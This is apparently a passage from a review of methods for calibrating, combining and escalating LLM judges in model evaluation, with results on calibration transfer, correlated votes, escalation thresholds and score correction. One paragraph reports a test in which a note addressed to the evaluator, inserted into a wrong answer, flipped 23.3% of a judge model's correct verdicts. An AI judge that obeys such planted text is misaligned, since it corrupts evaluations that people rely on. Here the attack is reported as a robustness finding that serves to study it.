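Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a calibration map fitted on one task works on another. Eight small judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, estimated the probability that answers were correct on eight 40-item tasks, including arithmetic, programming and summarising. The researchers fitted maps on 24 items from one task and tested them on 24 items from another, across 448 combinations of judge, old task and new task. They also fitted maps on 16 labelled items from the new task.

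| Map | Mean change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 labels on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling probably transferred badly because its extra constant reflects how often answers were right on the old task. Temperature scaling has no such constant, and even a few labels from the new task made it safer.

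Before any adjustment, the average Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 that a judge gets by always saying 50%. The best method in the table lowered it to 0.243, only slightly better than that baseline. A large $T$ moves every probability close to 50%, so most of the gain could have come from reducing the judges' unwarranted confidence.

Platt scaling fitted on another task was riskier for judges that started with better (lower) Brier scores, although the evidence for this trend is weak because it includes only one stronger judge. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with an average Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another task made 55% of their cases worse, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved their average score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Its score worsened by 0.052 with Platt scaling fitted on another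 task and improved by 0.052 with Platt scaling fitted on the new task.

Comparing accuracy on the two tasks can fail to predict whether a map will transfer. In an example from Afrin and Shihab, a judge gives half the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. On the first task, those probabilities are exactly right. On the second task, 75% of the answers rated at 25% are correct, as are 25% of those rated at 75%. Half of all answers are correct on each task, so accuracy is the same, but every probability on the second task is off by 50 points.

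In their data, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the harm from a borrowed Platt map was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. They also derived a formal test that uses the gap to reject bad maps, but it caught only 13% of them even with 1,024 labels. A small set of labels is therefore better used to fit a new map.

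Recalibrating a judge with a few labels doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, an audit of the typed decision model Jev, Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of three tasks using a few dozen labelled items. On new items, log loss improved from 0.496 to 0.304 for HaluEval but worsened from 0.449 to 0.475 for JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 for RewardBench. An evaluator therefore needs labelled items to fit the recalibration and separate ones to check that it improves on the judge's original probabilities.

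### Why more judges may add little

If five judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. LLM judges' errors are rarely close to independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same judge for up to five verdicts and measured the correlation $\rho$ between the errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the verdicts are all right or all wrong together.

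On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that tests whether judges recognise which answer follows an instruction, the correlation between votes, $\rho$, was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The paper accounts for this correlation with a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own chance of a right verdict and a high $\rho$ puts most items close to 0% or 100%. With an average accuracy of 75% and $\rho=0.68$, the model predicts that five votes raise accuracy only to 75.7%. Accounting for correlation reduced the median prediction error on LLMBar from 7.8 percentage points to 0.8.

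The smallest Qwen3 judge scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because its single-vote score was below 50%, five votes with independent errors would have lowered it to about 43%. Shared errors therefore limit how much voting can lower a score as well as how much it can raise one. Juries of different models did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

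Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that evaluators should usually keep even weak judges. The method estimates each judge's accuracy from labelled pairs, weights its votes accordingly, and adjusts the combined probability with beta calibration, a function with one input and three constants. On RewardBench 2, all 174 judges together had a log loss of 0.006, against 0.013 for the five most accurate. The full panel also beat the top five on the three other benchmarks, by smaller margins.

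In theory, if the relationship between the judges' votes and the truth is known exactly, adding another vote can't worsen a combiner's best possible Brier or log score, because the combiner can give a useless vote no weight. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time can help, since reversing its verdicts makes it as informative as a judge that is right 70% of the time.

Adding a weak judge can also improve the probabilities without changing any verdict. Suppose one judge is right 85% of the time, a second is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the shared verdict has a 91% chance of being right. When they disagree, the first judge's verdict has a 75% chance. The combined verdict is therefore always the first judge's, so accuracy stays at 85%, and an evaluator who selected judges by accuracy would see no reason to keep the second one. But the Brier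 score improves from 0.128 to 0.121.

The two findings are compatible because a judge's value depends on how much new information it adds to the others. A second judge that always repeats the first adds nothing, and the theory allows for a gain of zero. Repeated samples from one model add very little. A judge with partly different errors can help even if it is less accurate.

Combining judges does harm when the combiner treats related votes as independent. In Li's JudgeBench results before the final adjustment, the combiner gave at least 90% confidence on 87% of the pairs but was right on only 78% of those. The five most accurate judges also did better than all 38, with an accuracy of 79.3% against 73.9% and a Brier score of 0.159 against 0.229. The case for using all 38 judges therefore depends on the final adjustment.

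The scores after that adjustment are open to doubt because it raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. For each pair, the map receives only the share of judges who voted for a given answer. If that answer is right in one pair and wrong in another with the same vote share, the map must get one of them wrong. Perfect accuracy would therefore be very surprising unless the data almost always gave the right answer the same code. In that case, a map could score almost perfectly by returning nearly 100% every time, and the figures of 0.006 and 0.013 would reflect how close each panel came to doing so. Repeating the comparison with the right answer coded at random as 0 or 1 would show whether this happened.

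If every judge on a panel responds to tone in the same way, adding more judges doesn't remove the effect. However, the adjustment in Li's method can use features of the item, such as its topic. With enough labels, an evaluator could add a feature that marks hedged answers to correct a penalty that the whole panel applies to them, though the paper does not try this.

### Passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge

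With a panel, the user pays for every judge on every item. Escalation runs a cheap judge first and calls an expensive one only when the first judge's confidence is low. Jev suits the first role because it is cheap and fast. In timing tests by Li and colleagues, Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts and had a median response time of 0.15 seconds, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

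Their rule accepts Jev's verdict if the highest probability Jev assigns reaches a threshold. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the item without seeing Jev's verdict, and its decision is final. For pairs, Jev judges both orders and the rule averages the probabilities. The researchers used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold of 90%, then tested it on 1,610 others.

| Test pairs | Jev alone | With escalation | GPT-6 Astra alone | Pairs escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
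|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

Escalation can beat the stronger judge when the two judges make different mistakes. In the full set of 1,500 RewardBench pairs, only Jev was right on 60 and only GPT-6 Astra was right on 54. Jev's confidence tended to be low when it was wrong, so the rule sent many of its errors to GPT-6 Astra while keeping many of the verdicts that only Jev got right. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra was much better than Jev, and the rule mainly saved money.

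The researchers then ran a live test on 570 pairs from two new sets where Jev was weak. For each set, they used 100 labelled pairs to find the lowest threshold that would probably keep accuracy no more than two percentage points below GPT-6 Astra's. The resulting thresholds were strict, at 95% and 99%. Jev alone was right on 76.1% of the test pairs, while escalation and GPT-6 Astra alone were each right on 90.2%. The rule escalated 74% of the pairs and saved about a quarter of the cost.

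A threshold that works for one combination of judges may fail for another. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the second judge, a threshold of 70%, based on the original 96 pairs, lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points. In simulations, choosing a threshold by its average performance on the labelled pairs lowered accuracy by more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials, regardless of the number of labels. With 96 labels, allowing for chance when choosing the threshold, as in the live test, reduced that share to about 5%.

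The rule also can't catch an error that Jev makes confidently. On RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, a threshold of 90% gave 89.1% accuracy, one point below GPT-6 Astra alone. Matching GPT-6 Astra took a threshold of 99%, which escalated 76% of the pairs. No threshold would help with the general answers that had no source document, because Jev's confidence was uninformative there. Similarly, if a wording bias made Jev reject a correct hedged answer with 95% confidence, a 90% threshold would not escalate the item to GPT-6 Astra.

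Escalation also fails when the second judge repeats the first one's mistake. GPT-6 Astra repeated 15 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues also cite Rao and Callison-Burch, who compared Jev with three inexpensive LLM judges on rubric criteria. The three judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, and using Jev first saved money but hardly improved on the best single judge.

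Subramanian tested a newer version, Jev 1.14, along with 13 other typed decision models and four LLM judges. Jev had the lowest ECE, 0.019, compared with 0.038 to 0.087 for the LLM judges. But on RM-Bench its accuracy fell by 12.9 points when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. This was the smallest drop among the decision models, though GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points. The ECE may not reflect such drops because it pools pairs from several benchmarks, so opposite errors on elaborate and plain answers can cancel out.

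Calibration did not protect against text addressed to the judge either. When Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer, it reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts. The figure was below 5% for five of the other decision models.

Escalation worked in this study too, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the second judge and either Jev or another decision model, pplx-decider, as the first. On LLMBar, escalating 17% of the pairs matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, escalating 60% gave an accuracy of 92.3%, below Opus's 94.4%.

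A stronger model can also write a reference answer for a cheap judge to check against. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer for each question and asked the decision models whether each answer agreed with it. Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. The saving is largest when many answers share one reference. With 16 answers per question, the reference and all of Jev's verdicts cost about half a cent, compared with 8.3 cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. A reference should also reduce the effect of tone on the verdict, although an error in it would mislead the judge on every answer.

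### Correcting a reported total

Someone who needs only a system's overall score can leave the individual verdicts alone and correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose such a correction. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it fails. For their illustrative judge, these are 0.9 and 0.7. If a share $\theta$ of a system's answers is right, the judge passes a share

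$$q=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{q+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of a system's answers, the corrected score is $(0.6+0.7-1)/(0.9+0.7-1)=0.3/0.6$, or 50%. An evaluator estimates the sensitivity and specificity from a sample of answers with known labels.

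The formula assumes that both rates are the same for every system, which is false if the judge penalises hedges. Suppose two systems are each right half the time, but one hedges all its answers and the judge's sensitivity on hedged answers is 0.6. The judge passes 60% of the plain system's answers and 45% of the hedging system's. Correcting both figures with the judge's rates for plain answers gives 50% and 25%. The correction widens the apparent gap from 15 points to 25 because it divides every difference in pass rates by 0.6.

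Using a labelled sample with equal numbers of plain and hedged answers makes the comparison worse. The sensitivity then averages 0.75, and the corrected scores are 67% and 33%.

EMBER's figures for GPT-4o suggest that such a distortion can be large. If the correction uses GPT-4o's error rates on plain answers, a system that hedges and is right half the time would get a corrected score of 33%.

Estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind of wording removes the bias on average. With a sensitivity of 0.6, the hedging system's 45% becomes $0.15/0.3$, or 50%. But dividing by 0.3 magnifies chance errors twice as much as dividing by 0.6, as for the plain system. With 1,000 answers from each system, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points for the plain system and 5.2 for the hedging one, even if both rates are known exactly.
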